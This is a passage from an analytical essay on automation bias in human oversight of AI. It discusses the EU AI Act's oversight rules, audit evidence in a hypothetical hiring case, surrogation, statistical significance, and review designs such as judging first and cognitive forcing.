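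The modest wording also avoids the risk of prescribing a bad remedy, since researchers still disagree about what reduces automation bias. For example, lawmakers could have required the word "Verify" beside every recommendation, which didn't help Skitka's students. A direct order to reduce over-reliance could also lead companies to make their staff reject more output, including correct output.

Laux and Ruschemeier would leave the details to technical standards, which should refer to current research on how people work with AI. A draft standard on human oversight, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from Germany's standards institute, DIN, partly does this. Its contents list has one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it. DIN invited public comments until October 2026, so the clauses may still change.

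### Proving over-reliance

Another objection is that the rule may be unenforceable. Legal cases usually concern a particular failure, and a single decision rarely shows bias. An overseer who approved a wrong recommendation may have considered it carefully and agreed with it. Researchers establish automation bias by comparing many decisions, usually in an experiment, and recreating a company's decisions in an experiment would probably cost too much in most cases. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what the overseers were told and check the time stamps for signs of inattention.

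It can also be unclear what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which a provider considers its hiring system fair if a minority group's selection rate is at least 80% of the most successful group's. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system selects four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the system fails the provider's test. But selecting one more woman would have closed the gap, and an overseer could reasonably conclude that the selection was fair. EU discrimination law does not depend on the 80% threshold, so the overseer isn't bound by it.

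These difficulties matter more in a lawsuit about one rejected applicant than in a regulator's inspection. The duties concern how a provider designs a system and how a deployer arranges its oversight, and a regulator can examine both without proving that bias caused any particular decision. It can also examine thousands of decisions together, and it doesn't always need to know which decisions were right. For example, a log showing that the overseer never opened the applications is a sign of automation bias even if nobody can say who deserved an interview.

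### The overseer, the design and the workload

The wording of paragraph 4(b) also presents automation bias as a problem in the overseer's mind, although much of the cause lies elsewhere. Laux and Ruschemeier list factors such as tiredness, workload, the difficulty of the task, the design of the screen and accountability for the outcome. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, while the deployer controls the workload and the staffing. The Act mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties, even though the bias occurs on the deployer's premises.

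Article 14 is mainly a rule about design, and its first paragraph explicitly includes the tools through which people use the system. Article 26 requires deployers to give overseers the necessary support. Laux and Ruschemeier read the two articles together and conclude that deployers must also address the causes of automation bias that they control. This reading is plausible, since an overseer with a few seconds per decision hardly has the necessary support. But Article 26 also preserves deployers' freedom to organise their own resources, which a company could cite to defend giving overseers a heavy workload.

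Laux and Ruschemeier also ask why the Act omits algorithm aversion. A provider that worries only about over-reliance might make its system present its output as doubtful, and overseers would then reject too much of it. This would harm the deployer, as well as people who lost a loan or a job because an overseer rejected a correct recommendation. One possible justification is that lawmakers would rather tolerate human errors than let machines take over decisions unnoticed. This makes sense when the system is no better than the overseer. It is harder to defend to a patient whose doctor overruled a correct diagnosis, and the experiments with radiologists and fact-checkers suggest that such cases would be common.

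### A complete file without a judgment

Suppose that in 2028 a supermarket chain buys a new AI system to sort 2,400 applications for jobs as trainee managers. For each applicant, the system recommends an interview or a rejection. The chain appoints a personnel officer to oversee the system and sends the officer on a half-day course about the system and automation bias. The officer then approves all 2,400 recommendations in three hours.

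*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) gives examples of what an auditor's checklist might contain. The first three rows below follow those examples, and the other two come from Article 26.

| Item on the checklist | The chain's evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer knows about over-reliance | A signed course form | Whether the officer worked differently afterwards |
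| The overseer has had adequate training | A certificate and the slides | Whether the officer can recognise a bad recommendation |
| The overseer can stop the system | A stop button | Whether the officer would notice a reason to press it |
| The overseer has the authority to override | A letter of appointment | Whether the officer considered overriding anything |
| The deployer keeps the logs | 2,400 approvals with names and times | Whether anyone read the applications |

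Every document is genuine, and the chain passes. But the officer spent an average of 4.5 seconds on each application, too little time to read it, so nobody judged whether any of the recommendations was sound.

No one judged which of them were important, either. Some applicants lacked a qualification that the job requires by law, so no review could have got them an interview. Others were close to the cutoff, where a careful reading might have changed the result. The officer spent the same few seconds on each applicant and logged the same entry.

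Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and that companies can choose an arrangement first and justify it afterwards as the best possible. Training is especially easy to document. The European Union's 2026 amendments also relaxed a separate duty on AI literacy. Companies must now support their staff's learning, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

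### Evidence a regulator could ask for

The chain's own log would be a good place to start. Suppose the provider's documentation implies that 5% of the recommendations are wrong. That would be about 120 of the 2,400, and an officer who noticed only a quarter of them would have overridden about 30. This officer approved all 2,400, which is strong evidence that the officer wasn't judging them. A single approval wouldn't be evidence of this, because most recommendations are right.

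The inference depends on the error rate. If only one recommendation in a thousand were wrong, there would be two or three errors in the batch, and a careful officer might also have overridden none. The provider's figure may not hold for this chain's applicants. A company that knew regulators were counting overrides could also tell its staff to override a few recommendations at random.

A test with planted errors is harder to fake. Langer and colleagues suggest studies in which overseers monitor a system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect faulty outputs, step in when they should and override correctly. The chain could mix invented applicants into the queue, 20 of them with clearly wrong recommendations. An officer who approves every recommendation would catch none of these errors. An officer who normally catches half of such errors would miss all 20 only about once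 in a million tests. The test should also include invented applicants with correct recommendations, or an officer who rejected every recommendation would get a perfect score.

Such tests need people who know how to run them, and the chain may have to repeat them when the system or the staff change, which is a lot to ask of a small company. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, for instance by starting with a checklist and testing only when the results are unclear. This plan would not lead to a test at the supermarket chain, because its checklist results look perfectly clear. A regulator would do better to base the decision on the log, and require a test when approvals are very fast or overrides are suspiciously rare.

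A planted-error test still wouldn't show whether anyone had judged importance. To check that, a regulator could ask which applications the chain had picked out for closer reading and why, and which outcomes changed as a result. It could also ask the officer to explain a few decisions near the cutoff. These explanations would be more reliable if the officer had written them down at the time, because people can invent reasons afterwards.

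Rejected applicants may have another remedy under the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation. Its Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, with exceptions for consent, contracts and legal authorisation. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice looked at how a bank reached its decisions in practice. As Laux and Ruschemeier explain, a decision can count as automated if it depends decisively on a machine's output, even when a person had full power to decide otherwise. They argue that complying with the AI Act's oversight rules does not rule this out. The chain's file under the AI Act could therefore be complete and its 2,400 decisions still count as automated under privacy law.

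## What the cases share and where they differ

The fire warning in the pilots' simulator was false, whereas the supermarket chain's documents were all genuine. The pilots stopped before finding out whether the warning was true. A regulator who accepted the chain's file would also be stopping too early, because even genuine documents might not show that anyone oversaw anything.

The table sorts the cases by the three questions about the investment fund's figure, on declared criteria, fidelity and importance. The pilots and physicians had no written criteria, so for them the question about criteria becomes whether the output was right.

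| Case | What someone had checked | Question left open | Who could have answered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots and students with a faulty aid | Nothing | Whether the output was right | The pilot or student, from the gauges |
| Physicians given planted errors | Nothing | Whether the advice was right | The physician, given enough time |
| Radiologists who under-relied on AI | The AI's average accuracy | Whether this prediction was right and added anything | Researchers with data on both the AI and the radiologists |
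| Code that passed its tests | Behaviour on the test inputs | Fidelity | The project's maintainers |
| Valid proofs for Erdős problems | The logic of each proof | Fidelity and importance | Specialists who knew the literature |
| Research rated by AI | Whether the score was high enough | Importance | People who might use the research |
| Job applications under the AI Act | Certificates, authority and logs | Fidelity and importance | The personnel officer, with more than 4.5 seconds each |

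The answer was easiest to find in the cockpit, where it was on the same screen as the mistake. Feng's team needed a literature search and outside experts to find theirs. The radiologists differed from both because they could not have learned how much of the AI's evidence they had already counted by looking harder at the X-ray.

The cases also differ in how much a better machine would help. The pilots would have no errors to catch if their aid never failed, but even a flawless proof checker would accept a correct answer to the wrong problem.

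### The chance that a passing result matters

A short formula separates the two things that can go wrong after a result passes:

P(matters | passed) = P(meets intent | passed) × P(matters | meets intent and passed)

The vertical bar means "given that". The formula assumes that any result that matters also meets the intent, which is usually but not always true. The answer to a misread problem can be interesting in its own right, in which case the product is an underestimate.

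In the Erdős study, the first factor is 21%, because 13 of the 63 answers with valid proofs addressed the problem Erdős intended. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that 13 out of 700 isn't the rate at which the AI agent proves things, because some of the 13 solutions were already in the literature. If only the five seemingly new results count, the first factor falls to 8%.

The second factor depends on how important a result has to be to count. None of the new results merits a research paper by itself, and only one, the solution to problem 1051, is of mild interest to other mathematicians. Counting that one makes the second factor 1 in 13, ignoring any value in learning that someone had already solved a problem.

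A more accurate check improves only part of this. The next table compares the study's AI verifier with a hypothetical perfect one, leaving out the 12 answers the graders couldn't settle.

| | AI verifier | Perfect proof checker |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that pass | 200 | 63 |
| Passing answers that meet the intent | 13 of 200 (6.5%) | 13 of 63 (21%) |
| Answers meeting the intent that matter | 1 of 13 (8%) | 1 of 13 (8%) |
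| Passing answers that matter | 1 of 200 (0.5%) | 1 of 63 (1.6%) |

The perfect checker removes the 137 flawed answers, which triples the chance that a passing answer matters but can't raise it further. None of the flawed proofs met the intent, so removing them leaves the same 13 answers that did, and the share of those that matter stays at 1 in 13. Feng and colleagues likewise say that in their field, formal verifiers can settle correctness but only expert mathematicians can accurately assess significance.

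But a stronger problem-solver can raise the first factor even if it misreads problems just as often. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes an AI agent that worked on 30 open problems from researchers, mostly at ETH Zurich. Two of its responses correctly solved easier versions of the problems. If they concerned different problems, that is about 7% of the 30, the same share as the 50 misread problems out of 700 in the Erdős study. If the agent in the Erdős study had solved 200 problems as intended and still misread 50, the first factor would have been 80%. The 21% therefore applies to one agent and one list in December 2025, and would be a poor guess for AI proofs today.

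People can raise the second factor by choosing the problems carefully, as Bloom did for Epoch AI's benchmark. According to *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a human solution to any of the 68 problems would merit a paper in a high-level journal, so nearly every solution that meets the intent will matter. However, models succeed less often on such problems. The best model solved about 3% of them at $300 an attempt, or roughly $10,000 per solution, and 63 of the 68 were still open in September.

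METR's code review had the opposite pattern from the Erdős study. The first factor was about 39%, but the second was zero because the projects had fixed those bugs years earlier.

### Whether misreading a correct check is automation bias

The fund's analyst and Skitka's students behave in much the same way: they stop looking once a machine gives them a signal. Mosier and colleagues built their definition around this behavior, describing the machine's cue as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", which it can be whether or not it is correct.

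There is some evidence that people check less whether or not the advice they receive is correct. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment by Lyell and colleagues (2017), in which 120 final-year medical students used simulated prescribing software. In simple scenarios, wrong advice increased commission errors by 65.8% and omission errors by 33.3%, compared with no advice. Students made commission errors partly because they looked up less of the information that could have shown the advice was wrong. They had to decide how much to look up before knowing whether the software was right, so they presumably also looked up less when it was right, though this did no harm.

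The argument against comparing the cases is that the errors Mosier and colleagues counted in their experiments began with a machine failure, while the fund's program did not fail. It had no rule about retailers, so it was correct to report nothing about the department store.

A more serious difficulty is that automation bias requires contrary evidence within the person's reach, and often there was none. Someone who mistook Aletheia's answer to problem 75 for a solution to the problem Erdős intended would have needed outside experts to discover the error, so it would be unfair to call them biased. But a mathematician who reads Lean and thinks the code for OpenAI's paper proves Lech's conjecture only has to open the file to see that it doesn't. The analyst likewise had the fund's rule against retailers at hand. Both could have checked, and theirs would be the weak form of the bias because they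 never looked.

The fund's rule still contradicts only the analyst's conclusion, but how much this matters depends on what the screen shows. If the tick is labeled "units and year correct", the output is true, and it is the analyst who infers that the figure is important. If the program moves every passing figure into a column headed "key findings", the output amounts to a recommendation, and a bad one for a retailer the fund can't buy. Acting on it would be an ordinary commission error, even though the program runs the same check.

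On balance, it seems right to count the misreading of a correct check as automation bias when evidence about fidelity or importance was within reach and the person would have consulted it if there had been no mark. If the person would have ignored that evidence anyway, the error comes from carelessness and has little to do with the machine.

Like the Canadian judges, people who follow a system to protect themselves don't count as showing automation bias. An analyst whose manager counts approvals per hour has this reason to follow the system, and so do doctors who risk their licences by departing from the recommendations of NarxCare, a prescribing system that Jovchevski and colleagues mention.

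The second condition is hard to establish for any one person, but an experiment could test it by comparing groups. Researchers would give two groups the same correct results, show the pass marks to only one group, and compare how often each looked up the other evidence. None of the studies of code or mathematics did this. METR's maintainers all knew which changes had passed, so we can't tell how they would have reviewed them without knowing. Skitka's experiments measured errors when the aid failed, so how often a sound check has this effect is still unknown.

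### Surrogation in accounting research

Accounting researchers have studied a mistake closely related to this one, mostly without any AI. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) called it surrogation in *Lost in Translation*, and it occurs when managers act as though a measure were the goal it stands for. In an example from UNSW Business School's *How organisations can tackle unconscious bias in decision-making*, a mining company gets a high sustainability rating and believes it has carried out its sustainability strategy, although the communities around its mines are no better off.

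Auditors can do the same with their own procedures. *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation* (Akinyele, 2019) explains that an audit programme lists the minimum steps, and that an auditor who has completed them all may mistake this for a good audit.

Akinyele asked 80 online workers to imagine running a city's water treatment plant. They had to cut costs by changing the chemicals, and a consultant offered nine options. All nine kept microorganisms within the acceptable range but could still lower water quality, which might seriously affect people who were very old, very young or ill. Half the workers received a fixed $5 bonus. The other half received 20% of the plant's savings, converted into a few real dollars.

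On a scale from 1 to 9, where higher numbers indicated more surrogation, the average choice was 4.56 with fixed pay and 6.98 with pay for savings. The gap of 2.42 is about as large as the standard deviation within each group, a big effect for such a small change. Akinyele takes it as evidence that performance pay makes people lose sight of the goal.

This may only be evidence that people respond to pay. A worker could understand that "acceptable" is not the same as "good" and still pick the option that paid more. The same doubt applies to a real case in UNSW Business School's article, that of the American bank Wells Fargo. The bank measured success by the number of accounts per customer and ended up with 3.5 million unauthorised ones. The staff who opened them probably didn't think they were serving customers.

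Another part of Akinyele's experiment is closer to the pass-mark problem. Half the workers read that the city council wanted to maximise savings whatever the consultant warned, as long as the water stayed within the acceptable range. The rest read that the council also took warnings into account. The averages were 6.03 and 5.58, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.345). So explicitly telling people that only the declared criteria counted didn't clearly push them towards those criteria, although 80 people are too few to rule out a modest effect.

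Other experiments support the idea that surrogation is partly a failure to think about the difference between measure and goal. Choi and colleagues found more surrogation when managers' pay depended on one measure of a goal than when it depended on several, perhaps because having several makes it obvious that none of them is the goal. In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, the same researchers found less surrogation among managers who had helped select the strategy. *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023) reports that surrogation also fell when managers could adapt their measures, at least in a changing business environment and when investing in one thing meant giving up another.

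*An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* reports that people who surrogated less had more brain activity and took longer to respond. This is a correlation, but it resembles the result from the life-support simulator, where most people who accepted a wrong diagnosis hadn't checked it properly. People may fixate on a number even when their pay doesn't depend on it. Roland Berger's *Making your numbers* mentions research in which people did so simply because they knew someone was collecting the number, though this is a consultancy's second-hand account.

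Surrogation overlaps with misreading a correct check, but it can happen without a machine, and it concerns fidelity, because the manager has replaced the goal with the measure. The analyst can avoid surrogation completely and still report a figure that affects no decision.

### Statistical significance and practical importance

Scientists have been making a similar mistake with statistics for over a century. A result is statistically significant when data at least as extreme would have a low probability, usually below 5%, if there were no real effect. The 5% threshold is a declared criterion that software can check without error, and many programs print an asterisk beside results that pass.

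Suppose researchers test a blood pressure drug on 40,000 people, half of whom get a placebo. Blood pressure varies between people with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the average in the drug group is half a point lower. The standard error of the difference is 15 × √(1/20,000 + 1/20,000) = 0.15 points. The observed difference is 3.3 times the standard error, and if the drug had no effect, a difference that large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand trials. The result is highly statistically significant, but the effect is too small for a doctor to change a prescription because of it.

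With only ten people in each group, the standard error is 6.7 points, so a drop of 10 points is not statistically significant, even though it would matter a great deal to a patient. Because the asterisk depends on both the size of the study and the size of the effect, a reader who goes by asterisks alone would pick the useless drug.

In 1919 the psychologist Edwin Boring warned against confusing statistical significance with importance, and the American Statistical Association repeated the warning in 2016. The word "significant" adds to the confusion because it means "important" outside statistics.

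A researcher who looks only at the asterisk marking statistical significance has less of an excuse than most people in the earlier cases. The size of the effect is usually in the same row of the table, and nobody needs a literature search to see that half a point is tiny. So many trained people have overlooked this evidence, which suggests that making it available is often not enough.

### Writing importance into the criteria

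Medical researchers partly solve this problem by stating in advance how large an effect must be to matter. If the drug has to lower blood pressure by at least five points, the half-point result fails. This suggests that in the other cases too, when passing a check doesn't show that a result is important, people could write better criteria that include importance.

People should often turn at least part of the value-of-information calculation into a rule, and they can do so whenever the purpose is fixed and they know which facts would change the decision. *Optimizing the development and evaluation of complex interventions* describes "Go/No Go" rules, which set the minimum effect that a health programme must have in early testing before researchers pay for a full trial. The fund could do something similar by adding its rule against retailers to the program.

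Even a crude stand-in for the real goal can be worth using. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) simulated 200 experiments in which a company had to decide whether to launch a change. The outcome the company cared about was available for only some users, while a stand-in measure was available for all of them. Decisions based on the stand-in alone lost 57% less value than decisions based on the limited real data. The stand-in was slightly biased but much less noisy, and a launch decision depends mostly on whether the effect is positive. The simulation favored the stand-in in one respect, because it included no penalty for launching a useless change.

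A criterion for importance moves the difficulty from the second factor of the probability relation to the first. If the people who wrote the criteria intended them to select important results, then every result that meets their intent is important, and the second factor is 1. The whole problem is then in the first factor, which depends on whether the written rule expresses what they meant by "important". Somebody still has to judge that, but they can do it once for a thousand results instead of a thousand times, which is a considerable gain.

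The rule depends on how well people choose its criteria, and they tend to limit the thought they put into that choice. *Building less-flawed metrics* describes how people are often tempted to choose outcomes that are easy to measure, such as the number of lines of code a programmer writes, especially when the goal is vague. The go/no-go rules have the same weakness, because they rely on early outcomes to predict the one people care about. The BetterBirth programme, which prompted the paper, coached birth attendants in India to follow a safety checklist. The attendants followed more of it, but deaths and serious complications did not fall in a large trial.

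Importance can also change while the rule stays the same. OpenAI's October theorem would still have met a criterion favouring new limits on the zeros of the zeta function in late November, when the theorem was already redundant. Nobody can write a rule for a kind of result they haven't thought of. *FrontierMath Erdős* acknowledges a version of this. It notes that the benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them, and that Erdős was as celebrated for his questions as for his theorems.

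A numerical importance score can also mislead people who use it to pick winners. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) proves that a score can be as close to perfectly accurate as anyone likes and still rank the worst candidate first. Suppose the true importance of 1,000 results is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a score gets 999 of them exactly right but gives the least important one 101. The score accounts for nearly 99% of the variation in importance, yet it ranks the least important result first.

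That example is contrived, but ordinary random errors produce a milder form of the same problem. The highest-scoring result is more likely than most to have an inflated score, and the effect grows with the length of the list. Another theorem in the same paper shows that, in some cases, the top result out of ten looks better than it is by an average of at least 0.8 times the typical error. For the top result out of 1,000, the figure is about 2. An importance score is therefore least reliable when an AI system produces thousands of results and reports only the best one.

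### Formulas that predict better than experts

Despite their limits, rules often beat experts. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty comparisons of professionals' predictions with those of simple formulas, for outcomes such as whether a parolee would reoffend. The formulas nearly always did as well or better. Later reviews with far more data found the same pattern. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) combined 136 studies and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. The experts were clearly better in only eight of the studies.

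The advantage of formulas over expert judgment can be larger in hiring. *Mechanical versus clinical data combination in selection and admissions decisions* (Kuncel and colleagues, 2013) compared the two ways of combining the same information about applicants. Experts' overall impressions had a correlation of 0.28 with later job performance, compared with 0.44 for a formula.

This is a strong reason to distrust anyone who says that a judgment is too subtle for a rule. It also fits the radiologists and fact-checkers, who often did worse than the AI because they combined its evidence badly with their own. Experts also have no great record of judging importance, since the researchers behind the *TASTE* preferences often disagreed.

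But these studies all concern predictions of an outcome that someone had already chosen and that researchers could later observe, such as whether a parolee reoffends. The formulas could also draw on many earlier cases of the same kind. When a question about a result has this form, Meehl's evidence applies, and people should probably let a formula answer it. Examples include whether maintainers will merge a change and how many citations a paper will have in five years.

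No formula in this research was used to decide whether citations are the right thing to want. People had decided beforehand that reoffending or job performance mattered. Robyn Dawes, in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979), argued that people are good at choosing which facts to consider but bad at combining them. Even formulas that gave every fact the same weight did well, provided that someone who knew the subject had picked the facts. On this view, experts should help decide what makes a result important in a particular field, but should be much less confident in their overall verdict on each result.

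Unusual cases are harder to classify. In Meehl's example, a formula gives a high probability that a man will go to the cinema tonight because he goes every week. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should overrule the formula. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) takes a similar view of practitioners' models for estimating the long-term effects of product changes. The models treat each new experiment as one more from the same pool, but the people in charge often know how it differs from the earlier ones, and the paper considers it appropriate to adjust the estimate.

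They may be too optimistic, because experts who are free to overrule a formula tend to see too many exceptions. Still, real exceptions are probably more common among results that claim to be new than among parolees. The October theorem about prime numbers, for example, had hardly any precedents on which to base a formula for judging its importance.

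## Review practices that record checking and judging separately

When no formula can settle whether a result matters, somebody has to judge it, and other people need to be able to see whether anyone did. A click on "approve" doesn't show this, because it can mean either that a figure passed its check or that the analyst thinks it belongs in the quarterly report. An organisation can remove this ambiguity by recording the check and the judgement separately.

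### A record with two fields

The first field, "criteria met", names the check that the result passed and lists what the check did not examine. The second field, "importance", gives a judgment, who made it, when, and for what purpose. Until someone has made a judgment, the entry is "not yet judged". For the department store's emissions figure, the record might look like this once the program has run:

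| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Criteria met | Yes. The format program confirmed the number, the unit and the year, and found the figure in the company's report. |
| Not examined by the program | Which emissions the figure covers; later corrections; whether the fund may hold the shares |
| Importance | Not yet judged |

An analyst who looks up the fund's rule about retailers could then replace the last entry with "None for the decision whether to buy, because we can't hold retailers", and add a name and a date. The entry states its purpose because the same figure might matter a great deal in a study of emissions from shops, and the date is needed because importance can change, as it did for OpenAI's October theorem.

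Nobody can list everything a check leaves out. A short list based on past mistakes is probably more useful than a long one, because people are more likely to read it. The list also includes doubts about fidelity, such as whether the figure covers the emissions the fund cares about. An organisation that often finds its criteria were wrong may want a third field for these doubts.

The two-field record is a proposal, and the evidence for it is indirect. Some of it comes from *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, in which Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always let them decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI system nearly always got wrong, so deferring to it was usually a mistake.

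Participants declined to answer 36% of the time without AI, but only 6% of the time when they could ask it for advice. In a replication, the rate fell from 44% to 3%. In another of the five experiments, access to the AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. When the advice appeared automatically, participants declined 1% of the time, compared with 35% without it. Paying them for correct answers and fining them for wrong ones raised the rate with advice to only 7%.

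"Not yet judged" is the reviewer's way of saying "I don't know", and these results suggest that people will seldom leave it in place if a suggested answer appears beside it. A green tick may do less harm than the film advice did, because it doesn't rate importance. The form should hide any AI importance score until the reviewer has entered a judgment, since the score is a suggested answer. A "not yet judged" entry should also have a consequence; for instance, the fund could keep the figure out of the report's main findings.

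### Judging first

Hiding the score until the reviewer has decided is a form of judging first, or recording one's own judgment before seeing the output of the machine or the check. In several experiments, judging first tended to make people depend less on the AI, which helps when the AI is wrong and hurts when it is right.

*Who Goes First?* (2022) describes an experiment in which 19 veterinary radiologists checked animal X-rays for 33 possible findings. One group saw the AI's flags from the start. The other group recorded provisional diagnoses and could revise them after seeing the flags. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%.

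The researchers looked separately at the findings on which they expected radiologists to disagree least. When the AI was wrong about these, the radiologists who judged first were right 66% of the time, compared with 62% for the others. When the AI was right, those who judged first were right 94% of the time, compared with 96% for the others. With so few participants, these gaps could be due to chance, but they are in the expected directions.

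The radiologists who judged first hardly used the AI. They revised only 70 of 10,560 findings, about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with the AI. The AI was more accurate than they were (94% compared with 90%), so they would probably have done better to revise more.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 American physicians either to see an AI's opinion before answering or to answer first. The AI was a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had customised to compare its own diagnosis with the physician's. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored about nine points higher. The AI alone had the highest average score and the researchers planted no errors,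 so the physicians had more to gain from following it than from resisting it.

The trial also showed that a physician's answers can influence the AI's. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the AI, which had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering them. In a sample of these cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's own list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had not received the physician's answers. A second opinion that copies the first adds nothing, so system builders should withhold the person's judgment until the AI has produced its own.

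Ordinary readers show a similar pattern. In *First Impressions* (2026), people who had read users' reviews of a product often didn't change their opinion after seeing an AI summary of the reviews. Participants agreed with the summaries more when they saw them before the reviews.

An earlier judgment does not always protect people so well. The pathologists studied by Rosbach and colleagues had made estimates from the same images at least two weeks before, but still gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own. The veterinary radiologists had written down their diagnoses moments earlier. A recorded judgment may protect people mainly while it is fresh or still on the screen, though the two experiments differ in too many ways for this to be certain.

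Judging first has less downside when the question is importance. A doctor who ignores a correct diagnosis loses something valuable, but a pass mark doesn't show whether the result matters. Reviewers who judge first would, however, waste time on results that later fail the check. They can avoid this by judging how important the question is before anyone has an answer, as Thomas Bloom did when choosing open problems for Epoch AI's benchmark. The fund's analyst could write down which companies' emissions might change a decision before the program extracts any figures.

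### Other forms of cognitive forcing

Judging first is one of several cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt people to make them think before accepting an output. They are stricter than nudges like the one Qazi's group tested, which leave people free to carry on as before.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three forcing designs in an online experiment with 199 participants, who looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In one design, participants answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. In another, they had to click a button to see the suggestion, and in the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it. Other participants saw the suggestion immediately with an explanation, and some had no AI.

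| Share who identified the right ingredient | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with a forcing design |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on those questions. Across all questions, forcing raised the share of correct answers by only one point. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the 19-point gain on them alone would have added nearly 5 points overall. Participants must therefore have lost about 5 points on the questions where the AI was right. Whether forcing is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to accept a bad suggestion than to reject a good one.

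The three designs did about equally well, so the experiment is evidence for interrupting people in general but doesn't show that judging first works better than a pause.

Forcing doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 participants assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among participants with a low "need for cognition", meaning that they didn't much enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues had also found signs that people with a high need for cognition benefited more from forcing, although both groups became better at spotting the right ingredient when the AI was wrong.

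The effect of an interruption also depends on what it asks reviewers to do. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied 214 people doing writing tasks with an AI system that drafted a text and displayed the plan behind it. Before reviewing the draft, some participants had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, others had to consider how the outcome would change if a key step were different, and a third group did both. Asking about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without making the task more mentally demanding. Doing both was no better and may have been worse.

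The question about assumptions suits an output that has passed its check. An analyst who has to name one assumption behind the pass mark might think of the footnote about commuting and toner. This is a guess about how Ghosh's result would carry over, because nobody in that experiment was reviewing correct outputs with a pass mark.

### Reflection machines and defeaters

Once a fixed question becomes familiar, as it soon does, people can answer it without thinking. Reflection machines are meant to avoid this by asking questions that depend on the case. Jovchevski and colleagues describe them as tools that prompt a person to ask why a system made a recommendation, whether there are other interpretations, and what the system may have overlooked. A reflection machine for doctors might point out that a patient is unusual, or ask about a less likely diagnosis that would be dangerous to miss. The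 doctor has to respond before acting on the recommendation.

People may defer to the reflection machine as well. Jovchevski and colleagues think this risk is limited because the machine asks questions and doesn't supply facts or conclusions. This is partly convincing, since nobody can copy an answer from a question, but a question can still direct attention. If the machine asks a doctor about a patient's smoking, the doctor may think less about the patient's family history.

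Defeaters give reviewers contrary evidence directly. Veluwenkamp and Buijsman proposed the idea in 2025 and distinguished two kinds. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the data behind an output, such as a warning that the emissions table was a blurry scan. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the output is wrong, such as a later report in which the company gives a different figure for 2020. Jovchevski and colleagues prefer the rebutting kind for countering automation bias because it shows the contradiction to people who wouldn't have looked for it.

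Both kinds need some adjustment when the output is correct, because a useful defeater must then challenge the conclusion people draw from the output. The fund's software could display the Jelmoli footnote when an analyst moves the figure into the main findings. Evidence that settles the matter, such as the ban on retailers, belongs in the criteria, so defeaters are more useful for evidence that bears on a judgment without settling it.

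Jovchevski and colleagues propose these tools without testing them, and they acknowledge the difficulties. Reflection takes time that some operators don't have. Too many defeaters could overload people or get them into the habit of dismissing the warnings. Users and a conversational reflection machine might also adapt to each other over months until the questions become comfortable, and a test would have to run for months to detect this.

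### Explanations

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants and concluded that explanations often fail to reduce automation bias or make decisions more accurate. Explanations that are very technical or too simple can even strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. Organisations may prefer explanations because they don't interrupt anyone, but the review found more promise in getting people to put more effort into verification.

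Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, investigated how an explanation can backfire. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of twelve used cars was worth more than $15,000, with recommendations from an AI system. Half of the participants also saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to the recommendation. The system was 98% accurate, so the researchers altered some of its input data to produce clear errors. They counted "negative consultations", in which participants abandoned a correct judgment for a wrong recommendation.

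Explanations made the system seem more transparent, and Matschak and colleagues estimate that this had opposing effects. Perceived transparency was directly linked to fewer negative consultations. But people who found the system transparent also trusted its competence more and felt that it bore more of the responsibility for the decision, and both attitudes went with more negative consultations. In their statistical model, the effects add up as follows:

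−0.255 (direct) + 0.211 (through trust) + 0.217 (through responsibility) = 0.173

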